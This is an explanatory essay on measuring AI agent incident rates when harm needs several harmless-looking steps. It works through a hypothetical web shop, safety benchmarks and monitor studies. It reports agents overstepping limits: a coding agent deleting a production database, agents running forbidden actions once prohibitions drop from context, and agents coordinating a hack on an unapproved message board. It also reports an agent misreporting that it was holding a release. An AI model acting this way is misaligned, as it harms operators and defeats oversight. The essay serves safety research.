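# How to count opportunities for harm when an AI agent needs several steps to cause it

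## Why a chain of harmless-looking steps is hard to count

An incident rate for AI agents is the number of times agents cause a given harm divided by the number of chances they had to cause it. People can use it to compare two models, judge whether a safeguard works, or forecast how many incidents a wider deployment will bring. To calculate the rate, they must decide what counts as one chance. This is easy when a single action causes the harm, but when it takes several individually unremarkable actions, there are at least three defensible ways to count chances, and they give different rates from the same records.

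### Agents, steps and trajectories

An AI agent is a language model with tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services on a user's behalf, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains in its report on an incident described below. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts coding agents into sandboxed software projects, describes the loop in which an agent works. The model receives a request and some context, then produces either text or a tool call, such as a shell command. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the call and returns the output, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, uses up its budget of steps, or meets an error that makes further work impossible.

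A step is one action by the agent, such as a tool call, together with the response it gets. A trajectory is the full record of one run, from the initial task to the end. In SABER, it includes the commands, the tool outputs, the conversation and the resulting changes to the project. A trajectory from real use rather than a test is usually called a session.

With these terms the identity behind any incident rate is short:

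expected incidents = number of opportunities × propensity

An opportunity is a situation that the analyst counts as one chance for the harm to occur. Propensity is the probability that the agent causes the harm, given one opportunity. If there are N opportunities and opportunity i carries probability pᵢ, the expected number of incidents is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N, which equals N times the average of the pᵢ. This holds even when the opportunities are not independent, for example when behaviour in one session affects the next. But each opportunity must yield at most one incident, because otherwise the average that multiplies N would not be a probability.

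*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for the harm expected from people who misuse AI in cyberattacks or biological weapons work. The formula is N × P × h, where N is the yearly number of attack attempts "or opportunities", P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm per success. Setting h to one incident gives the identity above. For an attack in several phases, P is the product of the phases' conditional probabilities, so N still counts whole attacks. This works because a human attacker sets out to attack, which gives the attempt a beginning. When an agent is repairing a web shop, there is no such starting point, and the analyst has to decide where an attempt would have begun.

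Error rates depend on the chosen unit outside AI too. *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body dementia* reports an error rate of 18.3%, based on 21 errors in 115 opportunities (23 people each given a questionnaire of five items). The paper states the assumption that justifies this count, that a person can make only one prominent error per item. Dividing the same 21 errors by the number of people gives 0.91 errors per person (calculated here). This is an average, not a probability, because one person can err on several items.

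### A harm with one step

In April 2026 the software company PocketOS lost its production database. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent had run into a credentials problem while working in a non-production environment, and used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. The provider's interface required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the database.

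Opportunities for an agent to delete a production database with a single call are easy to count. A session counts as one if the agent holds a credential that allows that call. Access records identify these sessions and logs show the deletions, so two careful people would get nearly the same fraction of sessions with a deletion. They might disagree about whether to count sessions or tool calls, but they would agree on which line of the log records the harm.

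A machine can often find that line too. In one SABER task, the user asks an agent to deal with one project's old files, and one of the available tools empties a cache that several projects share. The harness marks the run as a violation as soon as the agent calls that tool, whatever the agent writes afterwards. Harm that builds up over several steps is harder for a machine to find. Fixed rules catch some of it, such as when an agent reads sensitive data and later sends it out. Hu and colleagues also have a language model read the record of the run and judge whether actions that looked benign individually combined to cause harm.

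### Dormant code, then a switch

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent maintains an online shop's software. In one change, it adds a function that returns customer records without checking who is asking. Developers like to have such a shortcut for testing, and the function does nothing until a setting is turned on. In a later change, the agent edits a configuration file and turns that setting on in the live shop, which lets strangers read the customer records.

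Placing the dormant code is the staging step, and switching it on is the enabling step. Together they form a chain, which is a set of steps that are each acceptable alone but together produce a specified harm. Here the harm is that the unapproved code runs live. The agent need not have planned it. It may have staged the function for a good reason and turned on the wrong setting three hours later.

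Both steps are everyday engineering. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes how teams ship unfinished features to production as "latent code which may never be turned on", so that many developers can work on one shared version of a program. Someone later switches the feature on for a random 1% of users as a trial, for half the users as an experiment, for paying customers only, or for everybody on the day a marketing campaign starts. Operators also keep switches that turn features off under heavy load. *Feature Flag*, an entry on the website of the software writer Martin Fowler, recommends a variant without a switch, in which developers build everything else first and add the button that leads to the new feature last. A good deal of switched-off code is never turned on. Teams move on to new priorities and forget their flags, according to *Feature flags*, a page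 of the guide Trunk Based Development.

So a search for dormant code in an agent's work will return mostly legitimate code, and a search for flipped settings mostly releases. A reviewer who sees only one of the two changes in the web shop will see either a test aid or a single edited line.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives a formal condition for this situation. The instruction must be harmless, each screen must be harmless on its own, and carrying out the instruction in light of all the screens must be harmful. In one example, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C, and another records that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The example combines facts rather than actions, but the same condition can describe a chain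 of steps a₁ to aₙ, where harm(aᵢ) is false for every i and harm(a₁, …, aₙ) is true. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the pages seemed harmless on their own. Human annotators who saw single pages from the harmful versions flagged 2 of 144.

Chains of harmless-looking steps have also caused damage with no AI involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described one case in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The broker Knight stopped using a function of its order router in 2003 but left the code in place and callable. In 2012 Knight wrote a new feature that reused the flag that had once activated the old function, and meant to delete the old code in the same release. A technician did not install the release on one of eight servers. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and triggered the old function, which sent millions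 of orders into the market over about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC described failures of control and review rather than ill intent.

One could count Knight's opportunities for this accident as one piece of leftover code, eight server installations, or all the orders that arrived with the flag, 212 of which the faulty server processed. Each count describes something real, but they give different accident rates of 1, 1/8 and, for the orders on the faulty server alone, 1/212. The last is a poor probability in any case because the orders share one cause.

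### Three ways to count a chance

An analyst with the web shop's logs faces the same choice. If the harm occurred k times, the analyst can divide k by the number of first steps. Each placement of dormant code is then one opportunity, and the propensity is the probability that the agent goes on to enable that code in the live shop. This focuses the analysis on sessions where the agent had taken a first step. But the rate doesn't measure how often agents take that step, and it depends on which of the many forgotten flags the analyst counts as first steps.

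Whole trajectories are easier to count. The denominator becomes the number of open sessions, meaning sessions whose tools and permissions make every step of the chain possible, whether or not they contain any dormant code. A ten-minute session then counts as much as a three-day one.

The most fine-grained of the three units is the decision point, a moment when the agent could take the next step of the chain. The next step is placing the code before staging and switching it on afterward. Longer sessions contribute more decision points, which seems right for a harm that needs time, but someone has to define what "could" means at each line of a log.

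The choice of unit changes the published rate, because the same number of harmful events, k, is divided by a different total. It also changes the error bars. Decision points within a session depend on each other, so an analyst who treats a thousand of them as independent trials will claim far too much precision. Forecasts change too, since next year's deployment may have the same number of sessions but ten times as many decision points. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, warns that published rates per tool call, per turn and per minute are not comparable until someone settles on a common unit.

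### Long-running models

OpenAI reported this problem from its internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, in a post published on 20 July 2026, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. OpenAI wrote that many safety controls deal with individual actions, by blocking those that are not allowed and asking the user about sensitive ones. It no longer considers this enough for work that unfolds over hours, days or weeks, because each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI had paused access to the model after seeing unwanted behaviour, and it restored limited access after adding, among other things, a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory.

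This developer's first-hand account of its own model is good evidence that harmless-looking sequences with bad ends occur in real work, but it gives no rate. Frequencies have to come from constructed tests such as SABER, where harm arose from a sequence of individually benign-looking actions in 5.7% of runs for the best of 13 models and 37.6% for the worst. These shares leave out runs in which the agent failed at the task or refused it unnecessarily. In tasks where the user's request was legitimate and the project contained no malicious instruction, the share across all models was 15.0%. Hu and colleagues designed every task around a hazard, so the figures do not carry over to ordinary sessions, but they do show that the pattern can occur without a malicious user or a planted instruction.

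OpenAI also wrote that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This is true only if opportunities are counted in units smaller than a session. If each session counts as one opportunity, a model that works for a week has had the same number as a model that gave up after ten minutes, and its persistence appears as a higher propensity. If each decision point counts as one, the week-long session contains many opportunities, and the propensity at each may be no higher than in the shorter session.

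A comparison in SABER has the same ambiguity. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm of any kind, in one step or several, in 79.6% of the runs that count, against 72.4% for the older DeepSeek-V3, and it failed at far fewer tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that better task execution exposes the newer model to more opportunities for unsafe changes. A rate per run can't distinguish this explanation from the newer model being more prone to harm at each decision point. Comparing the models over equal numbers of decision points could, because the gap should disappear under the first explanation and remain under the second.

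## Writing down the chain before counting

An analyst who defines the chain while reading the log will tend to fit the definition to the cases that stand out. Bouke therefore requires analysts to fix the unit of counting in advance and apply it identically across conditions. For a chain, someone should also write down the harm, the steps and their order, the other routes to the same harm, the permissions each step requires, and when the chain opens and ends, before anyone reads a log. The worked example is the web shop's two steps, staging and enabling.

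### The harm as a checkable effect

The chain starts with the harm, described as an outcome that someone can check without asking the agent. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as such an outcome, which occurs when an agent takes an action its operator has not authorised, the action changes something outside the agent, and no safeguard stops the change. Considering or announcing a forbidden action does not count, nor does attempting one that the system blocks.

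For the web shop, the entry could state that the live shop runs a version that contains the function, that the function's setting is on, and that nobody with authority over releases has approved it for live use. An analyst can check the first two parts in the release and configuration histories, and the third in the approval records. The entry leaves out whether a stranger ever read the customer records. Such a theft would be worse, but it depends on who visits the shop, so waiting for one would measure the visitors as well as the agent.

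The word "approved" matters because the same two edits are a normal release, not an incident, if somebody has approved their combined result. Bouke treats an action as out of scope if it addresses a resource outside the set that the operator or the environment permits. Neither edit in the web shop is out of scope under that rule, because the agent may change both the code and the configuration. The operator therefore also needs a rule about outcomes, such as "no page returns customer records without a login".

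### Steps, routes and permissions

Next come the events that the harm needs, with the trace each leaves and what makes it possible.

| Event | Trace in the records | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Staging (agent) | A change adds the function to the shared code, behind a setting that is off | Write access to the code and the right to merge changes |
| Release (person or automatic pipeline) | The live servers run a version that includes the change | The shop's normal release process |
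| Enabling (agent) | The setting goes from off to on in the live configuration | Write access to the live configuration |

The release is easy to forget because the agent doesn't perform it. But the function can't run in the live shop until it is released, so an analyst who leaves out the release will date some incidents too early and record others that never happened.

The agent can make its two edits in either order. It could turn the setting on first, when no code reads it yet, and add the function a week later. The harm would then occur with the next release. A search for only dormant code would miss the first step of this chain, because that step is a dormant setting.

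The agent could reach the same live function by other routes. It could add the function with the setting already on, which takes only one step. It could attach the function to an old setting that is already on in the live shop, a mistake related to the reused flag at Knight Capital. It could also switch on a shortcut that a human developer left behind, or persuade a person to flip the switch. The analyst should list these routes and decide which ones the rate covers, because the numerator and the denominator must cover the same ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent staged 50 functions and six unapproved functions went live, two of which a human had written. Four of the 50 stagings led to harm, a rate of 8%. Dividing all six by 50 would give 12%, because it would include the two functions the agent didn't stage.

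The permissions determine which sessions are open. A session is not open if the agent can access the code but not the live configuration, no matter how much dormant code it writes. The analyst should record what a credential allows rather than what its owner meant it for, because the two can differ, as they did at PocketOS.

### When the chain opens and when it ends

The web shop's chain opens when the staging change enters the shared code. From then on, the agent can take the next step.

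The chain ends in harm at the point where nobody can undo the result. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,139 simulated trajectories that each end in a hazard, and it marks two turns in each one. The earliest-signal turn is where the first observable precursor of the risk appears, and the trigger turn is where the harm happens or becomes unavoidable. In one example, the signal is a report from the environment that the files an agent is about to delete carry a critical-asset tag. The trigger comes when the agent bypasses the confirmation and deletes them in a batch. A monitor that intervenes between these turns has evidence of the risk and can still prevent the harm.

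In the web shop, the trigger is the moment the new configuration takes effect with the function already released. Switching the setting off an hour later closes the vulnerability but does not undo the copying of any records already taken. If a person has to confirm configuration changes, the trigger is that confirmation instead of the agent's edit.

An analyst should distinguish the earliest signal from the staging step. A signal is something an observer could recognise as a risk at the time. Staging looks like ordinary work and may give no signal. The first warning is then the edit to the live setting, and the harm follows at once. Sun and colleagues require the signal to come at least one turn before the trigger, so their benchmark would exclude a chain like this.

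A chain can also lapse without harm if someone deletes the function, adds a login check to it or approves it for live use. If the agent loses access to the live configuration, the chain lapses for that agent, although another may still complete it. Developers forget many of their flags, so much dormant code meets none of these conditions, and the analyst also needs a time limit. Ninety days would be reasonable for a team that cleans up its flags every quarter. Under that limit, the chain for Knight's leftover function would have lapsed in 2003, nine years before the accident. A longer limit catches such cases but delays the final count, so the right length depends on how long unused code stays callable in the system.

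Time limits matter most when a chain crosses sessions. An agent might stage the function on Monday, and a different session, perhaps with a different model, might enable it on Thursday. If the first session could only edit code and the second could only edit configuration, neither was open, so a count of open sessions would include no opportunity for a harm that did occur. The specification therefore has to name what links the sessions. Here it is the code repository, and the name of the setting identifies the chain. The analyst can then group all sessions that work on the same repository and check whether the group was open. Alternatively, the analyst can limit the rate to chains that start and finish in one session and state that limit beside the result. The specification should also state whether a chain still counts if a person or another agent takes the last step.

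### Effect or intent

The specification so far leaves out the agent's intent. Whether to include it is the hardest choice, because dormant code is normal in engineering. A definition based only on effects counts accidents along with sabotage, but adding intent requires someone to judge the agent's reasoning.

One advantage of counting by effect is that it reflects the harm to customers, whose records are equally exposed whether or not the agent intended it. The analyst can also apply the same check to every model, including one that shows no readable reasoning. Bouke takes this approach and counts an out-of-scope attempt "regardless of intent". Ying and colleagues labelled each run from the recorded state of a simulated environment and had a language model judge every run without seeing those labels. In their main experiment, the judge agreed with the labels on 94.50% of 1,200 runs. Most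 disagreements arose because the judge treated a skipped procedure as a loss of control when no unauthorised change had occurred.

Supporters of a definition by intent can reply that a total mixing careless releases with deliberate backdoors does little to help decide what to do. A stricter release process might fix careless releases, while deliberate backdoors might be a reason to withdraw the model. Accidents should grow roughly with the amount of work, but an agent that means to activate its code can wait until nobody is watching, so a rate measured under close supervision may be far too low for unsupervised work. Counting by effect also misses an agent that stages code on purpose but fails to enable it because a reviewer happens to delete it first.

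Intent is hard to establish from a record, however. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can diagnose 1,000 completed trajectories, some of which contain a risk that enters early and takes effect several turns later. GPT-5.4 did fairly well at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, with an F1 score of 76.7%. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the model flags.) It named the correct source of the risk in only 33.6% of unsafe runs and the correct type of failure in 13.5%. Some of these errors reflect similar categories, since human annotators agreed on the type of failure only 67.3% of the time. Still, the source of a risk, such as a malicious user or a corrupted tool, often leaves a trace in the log, whereas an agent's intention may not.

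In one run in *The Missing Boundary*, an agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on its next turn. A judge could call this deception, but it could also be a mistake by an agent that no longer had the instruction to wait for confirmation. Ying and colleagues know the instruction was missing because they had removed it, but an analyst with an ordinary log might not know that.

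It seems better to define the harm by its effect and to record any evidence of intent as a separate label on each counted event. Errors in the labels then don't change the total. Deliberate attempts that failed need a separate count, which will be less reliable than the main one.

### What the environment contributes

The entry on permissions can change a rate more than any property of the model. Ying and colleagues tested this with five models in six simulated workplace settings, such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish or stop safely without exceeding its authority.

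The experiment varied three things independently. Some agents worked under time pressure or similar demands. For some, the harness replaced the history after a fixed turn with a summary that kept the goal and the progress but dropped the prohibitions. In only half of the runs, the environment offered a tool for an unauthorised action once the agent had completed the permitted steps. With five repetitions of each combination, there were 1,200 runs. The table below shows the share of runs that ended in loss of control, averaged over the levels of pressure, with 300 runs in each cell.

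| | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions still in the agent's context | 0% | 9.33% |
| Prohibitions dropped from the summary | 0% | 55.00% |

The two zeros follow from the design. Loss of control requires an unauthorised action that takes effect, and no such action was available in these runs, so the zeros are not evidence of how careful the models were. Counting runs in which the harm was impossible also lowers the overall rate. The 193 losses of control are 16.1% of all 1,200 runs but 32.2% of the 600 runs with an opportunity. Adding another 1,200 runs without the tool would halve the first figure without changing any model's behaviour.

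Even among runs with the tool, the rate of loss of control varied widely by task. It was 39.0% of all runs when the task was to recover a missing file and 2.0% when the task was to improve a model's evaluation score. Only half of the runs offered the unauthorised action, so the rates among runs with an opportunity were 78% and 4% (calculated here). A change in the mix of tasks from one month to the next could therefore change the average rate substantially.

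Dropped prohibitions also belong in the records, because they raise the propensity without changing the number of opportunities. In a follow-up, an agent had to prepare the rollback of a failed software deployment but was not allowed to carry it out. The tool for doing so became available only after a test had failed. When the summary left out the prohibition, the model hy4-preview ran the rollback on its next turn. When the summary kept it, the same model asked the person in charge. Across four such settings and all five models, loss of control occurred in 87 of 100 runs without the prohibitions and in none of 100 runs with a summary that kept them. A harness update that shortens summaries could therefore multiply an incident rate even though the model stays the same. This would be visible in a log that records whether the prohibitions were still in context at each opportunity.

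The experiment does not strictly involve a chain of harmless steps, because the last action was forbidden on its own. Its environments were also simulations built around a tempting tool, so the 55% is not an estimate for real deployments. The point about timing still applies to the web shop. The agent's opportunity to enable the function begins when the function is available and the agent can edit the live setting, so the hours before that should not count as time in which it resisted.

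### Finding the first step in a record

A specification helps only if people or models can find its steps in a log, which may be hard early in a chain of harmless-looking steps. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) split harmful tasks into steps that each look legitimate and gave descriptions of the steps to four safety classifiers. No classifier flagged more than 5% of the 2,653 cases from the first step alone, and the best one flagged 27% when given all the steps.

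Labels of time points can be fairly consistent under good conditions. For PASTABench, two language models independently marked the earliest-signal and trigger turns. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.756, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers later agreed with 90.4% of the annotations. But Sun and colleagues discarded trajectories when they couldn't resolve a disagreement, which an analyst with a real log can't do.

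Models that had to find the moment as the run unfolded did much worse. The best of the 16 models, GPT-4o, stopped the run between signal and trigger and named the right kind of risk in 40.74% of trajectories. On average, the models stopped 46.61% of trajectories before any signal had appeared, often in response to a single word. In a flight booking, Llama-3.1-8B raised the alarm at an ordinary payment page in round 2, but the real problem, a mismatched name, appeared in round 6. A labeller that reacted to words in this way would probably flag a lot of harmless code in a web shop for containing "bypass" or "debug".

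*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models locate risky steps when they can see the whole record. Its 596 trajectories average 24 steps and contain no attacks, so all risk comes from the agent's own mistakes. On the synthetic trajectories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an average F1 of 80.34 for deciding whether a trajectory was risky. When models had to locate the risky steps and assign each to one of twelve types, the best score in the main comparison was 36.74, by Claude Opus 4.6. Trained humans scored 73.20.

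That last score is stricter than a count requires, because it also depends on the type of mistake, which an analyst who counts first steps doesn't need. When the type is ignored, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 60% precision and 59% recall in the version of the task with five broad categories. These figures are still generous, because a guess counted as correct if it fell within three steps of the true position. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses one as a labeller should expect such errors and measure them.

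If a log contains F true first steps, a labeller will report F × recall / precision first steps. Sonnet's missed steps and false positives nearly cancel, so its total is almost right, although four in ten of the steps it reports are wrong. With the precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report, GLM-5 would report 65 first steps where there are 100, and GPT-5.5 would report 108 (calculated here, assuming that first steps are as easy to find as the benchmark's risky steps). If ten of the 100 chains ended in harm, the true propensity would be 10%, but the analyst would publish 15.4% using GLM-5 and 9.3% using GPT-5.5.

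First steps are also much rarer in real logs than in a benchmark, so false alarms matter more. Wang and colleagues cut off each unsafe trajectory after its first risky action and mixed the resulting fragments with harmless ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 45% of the unsafe fragments, the most of any general-purpose model, and 13% of the harmless ones. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 sessions, 20 of which contain a true first step, the same rates would produce 9 correct flags and 127 false ones. The denominator would be the 136 flagged sessions instead of the 20 with a true first step, and the propensity would look almost seven times lower than it is.

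Hindsight has the opposite effect. GPT-5.5 recognised 85.5% of the unsafe trajectories when it could read them to the end. A labeller who knows that a session ended badly will search it for the staging step, but may miss the same step in a session where nothing followed. The denominator then leaves out some unfinished chains, which makes the agent seem more likely to complete a chain it has started than it is.

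The best protection is to define the first step by features that a script can check. For staging, this could be any merged change that adds code that runs only when a named setting is on, if that setting is off in the live shop. Applying this definition doesn't require judging whether the code looks risky, and the session's outcome can't affect the count. The script will count every ordinary feature flag, so the propensity will be low, but two analysts will get nearly the same denominator. They can then estimate the script's precision and recall by checking a random sample of changes by hand, including changes the script did not flag, and correct the script's count by multiplying it by precision / recall.

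## One log counted three ways: first step, trajectory, decision point

The rates this section calculates from the web shop's log show how far apart careful analysts' results can be when the analysts agree on all the facts and differ only in the unit they count. The log is invented, so the rates are not evidence of how real agents behave.

### The invented log

A coding agent works on the shop's software in 10,000 sessions. It can complete the chain in only 2,000 of them, because in the other 8,000 it has no write access to the live configuration.

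In the open sessions, the analyst counts a staging point whenever the agent merges a change and has not yet staged anything, because the agent could have put the dormant function into that change. There are 12,000 staging points, and the agent stages the function at 40 of them, each in a different session.

The analyst counts an enabling point whenever the agent edits the live configuration while the function is on the live servers. The 40 sessions contain 120 enabling points. At 10 of these, each in a different session, the agent switches the function on without approval. The other 30 sessions end with the function still off.

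To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the analyst labelled every step correctly, each session contains at most one chain, and no chain crosses sessions.

| Unit | Opportunities | Harms per opportunity | Opportunities × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 10,000 | 10/10,000 = 0.1% | 10 |
| Open session | 2,000 | 10/2,000 = 0.5% | 10 |
| First step taken | 40 | 10/40 = 25% | 10 |
| Decision point | 12,120 | 10/12,120 = 0.08% | 10 |

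The rate per first step taken is 303 times the rate per decision point. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes a similar choice for hospitals. A hospital could count every output of its AI models, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms would give very different rates depending on which it counts.

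The 12,120 decision points in the invented log include 12,000 for staging and 120 for enabling, and the analyst can also calculate a hazard for each step. A hazard is the probability that an event happens at a decision point, given that it has not happened before. The hazard is 40/12,000, or 0.33%, for staging and 10/120, or 8.3%, for enabling.

### Why every unit returns ten incidents

The last column of the table is the same in every row because the number of opportunities cancels. With k harms in N opportunities, the rate is k/N, and N × k/N is k whatever N counts. If the shop's developers drank 3,000 cups of coffee over the same period, there was one harm per 300 cups, and multiplying the two gives ten again. Getting back the observed number of incidents checks the arithmetic, but not whether the unit is a good one. The invented log can't test that. It would take a second log with a different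 number of opportunities, where a useful rate should still predict the number of harms.

The same cancellation occurs in published work. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied conflicts in which a model must either take a harmful action to keep a goal it has been given or refuse and lose the goal. They write the rate of harmful action as a product:

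harmful runs / all runs = (resolved runs / all runs) × (harmful runs / resolved runs)

A run is resolved if it ends in the harmful action or a refusal. In the most realistic setting tested, a simulated mailbox that the model had to search with tools, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct took the harmful action in 2.8% of 1,880 runs and reached neither outcome in 84%. Of the 16% that were resolved, about 17.5% ended in the harmful action (calculated here).

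Both rates are based on the same number of harmful runs, but someone who sees only the 2.8% might think the model was refusing, when in most runs it never reached the decision point. The split is approximate because a language model assigned the labels, and an author who checked 30 of them agreed with only 25.

The 0.5% in the table for the invented log is likewise the product of two rates. The agent stages in 2% of open sessions (40/2,000) and enables in 25% of the sessions where it has staged (10/40).

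Calculating the number of harms from the two hazards also requires the average number of enabling points that a staged function meets, which is three. The 12,000 staging points produce 12,000 × 1/300 = 40 staged functions, which lead to 40 × 3 × 1/12 = 10 harms. Multiplying only the two hazards gives 1/300 × 1/12 = 1/3,600, which would predict only 3.3 harms over 12,000 staging points.

### The trajectory as the unit

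The case for counting trajectories is that what matters to the shop's customers is whether strangers can read their records when the agent finishes a piece of work, however many changes it merged along the way. The owner would probably want to know how likely that harm is if the agent gets this access for one piece of work, and a rate per open session gives that likelihood.

Counting trajectories also suits a harm that is hard to see in any single step. This difficulty is why the safety method in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) processes the trajectory so far before each action. An analyst who counts trajectories needs to know only whether the harm occurred and whether the session was open, not which step began the harm.

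That saves a lot of work. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they run, needed the first hazardous step of each unsafe trajectory in four benchmarks. Where a benchmark had no reliable labels, GPT-5.1 proposed a step, two people reviewed it independently, and the team resolved any disagreements. Some records still didn't support a clear answer. The team left those trajectories out of the timing measures but kept their overall label as unsafe, so an analyst counting trajectories could still have included them.

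The choice between all 10,000 sessions and the 2,000 open ones resembles a standard distinction in epidemiology. *Chapter 2. Definitions and Concepts*, a review by the US Federal Highway Administration, explains that cumulative incidence is the number of events divided by the number of people at risk. In the web shop, the open sessions correspond to the people at risk. The 0.1% is still useful to an operator who wants to know what share of all sessions end in this harm, although sessions in which the harm is impossible dilute it, as such runs did in the experiment by Ying and colleagues.

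A rate per session doesn't show how long the sessions were. Suppose half of the 2,000 open sessions had two staging points each and the other half had ten, which again makes 12,000 staging points. If the hazard of staging was the same at every point and a quarter of staged functions went live in both groups, the rate per session would be 0.17% for short sessions and 0.83% for long ones. An operator who relied on the overall rate of 0.5% would overestimate the risk in quick fixes and underestimate it in long projects.

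Real differences in length are much larger than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch lasted around 45 seconds. In early January 2026, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, at least 60 times as long. Three months earlier, the longest one in a thousand had lasted more than a time that was itself under 25 minutes, while the median had hardly changed. These are stretches of work within sessions, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January. A count that gives each stretch the same weight would not have shown the change.

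### The first step, possible or taken

"The first step is the opportunity" can mean that the agent could take the first step or that it did. In the invented log, the agent could stage the function in 2,000 sessions and staged it in 40. The ten harms therefore give a rate of 0.5% if every session where the agent could take the step counts, or 25% if only those where it took the step count. Anyone who publishes such a rate should state which sessions were counted.

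The two readings also differ in where the opportunity comes from. An open session comes from the environment, because an operator has issued credentials that permit every step of the chain, while a staged function comes from the agent, which wrote it.

The choice of unit changes what each factor in the identity "number of opportunities × propensity" measures. If the unit is an open session, the number of opportunities describes the deployment, and only the propensity reflects the agent's behaviour. If the unit is a staged function, both factors reflect the agent's behaviour, since the 40 opportunities are 2,000 open sessions times a 2% chance that the agent stages a function. The 40 therefore doesn't measure how much people used the agent.

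Santoro argues that each denominator implies a different theory of where responsibility lies, which seems right here. An operator can reduce the 2,000 by withdrawing credentials, but reducing the 40 without changing anyone's access requires changing what the agent does.

Using open sessions as the unit keeps the operator's decisions about access out of the propensity, but the propensity still describes an agent in a particular environment. Bouke notes that an agent's tendency to attempt something out of scope depends on what the environment offers, what feedback it gives and what it has already blocked.

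In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents created their own opportunity for harm. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days, using a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them found one another on the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to the same article.

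If joining the board counts as the first step, about 58% of the agents that took it went on to attack. If every agent OpenAI launched counts as an opportunity, the share is at most 3.5%, taking "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000. Both percentages are calculated here. The attackers acted together in one incident, so neither percentage is a rate of separate incidents.

Axios also reports that a single agent created the board. That agent made its own opportunity, while the agents that found the board later encountered it as part of their environment. An analyst who wants to separate these two sources of opportunity must therefore say whether "agent" means one run or the whole group. The same would apply in the web shop if one session staged the function and another came across it.

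Counting first steps taken is useful mainly for early warning. The invented log contains four times as many stagings as harms, and each staging comes before any harm it leads to. If stagings doubled in a month, the operator could respond before anyone's records were exposed. A reviewer who finds a dormant function that the agent wrote can also use the share of stagings that led to harm to estimate how likely the agent is to switch it on. In the invented log that share is 25%, high enough to justify removing the function that day, although a rate based on 40 cases has wide error bars.

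But this rate doesn't reflect how often the agent takes the first step. Suppose the agent had staged functions in 400 of the open sessions and still enabled only ten. The rate per first step taken would fall from 25% to 2.5%. The agent would look ten times safer, even though it had done the same damage and left 390 dormant functions behind instead of 30. The rate per open session would still be 0.5%.

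An experiment by Jaipersaud and Creager shows how little a rate of follow-through can reveal about the total. They had the model choose between harm and refusal with a single token and then act through a tool. For some runs they inserted the choice themselves. After an inserted harmful choice, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time, and after an inserted refusal about 3% of the time. If w is the probability that the model makes the harmful choice on its own, the overall rate of harmful action is approximately

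0.034 + 0.947 × w

Harm occurs in about 4% of runs when w is 1% and in about 89% when w is 90% (calculated here), though the 98% is the same in both cases. The experiment covered only one model, and the choice was a stated answer to a short prompt, so the close link between choice and action may not hold for agents doing longer work. The algebra would still apply, with different numbers. The 3% also matters, because a count of harmful first choices would miss that harm.

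First-step labels from other sources may also have a different meaning. *DreamGuard* defines the first hazardous step as the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary on its own, and excludes actions that merely look sensitive. In the web shop, that step would be the enabling edit, because the staged function does nothing while its setting is off. An analyst who used such labels as the denominator would count ten first steps and ten harms, a rate of 100%.

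### The decision point as the unit

Counting by decision point shows where in the chain the risk arises, which helps in deciding where to put a safeguard. In the invented log, the agent took the next step at 0.33% of staging points and 8.3% of enabling points. If a person reviewed every staging point and caught every dormant function, preventing the ten harms would take 12,000 reviews, or 1,200 per harm. Reviewing only the enabling points would take 12 per harm. But a configuration edit is an enabling point only if a dormant function is present. If nobody has looked for dormant functions, the reviewer would have to check every configuration edit in all 2,000 open sessions.

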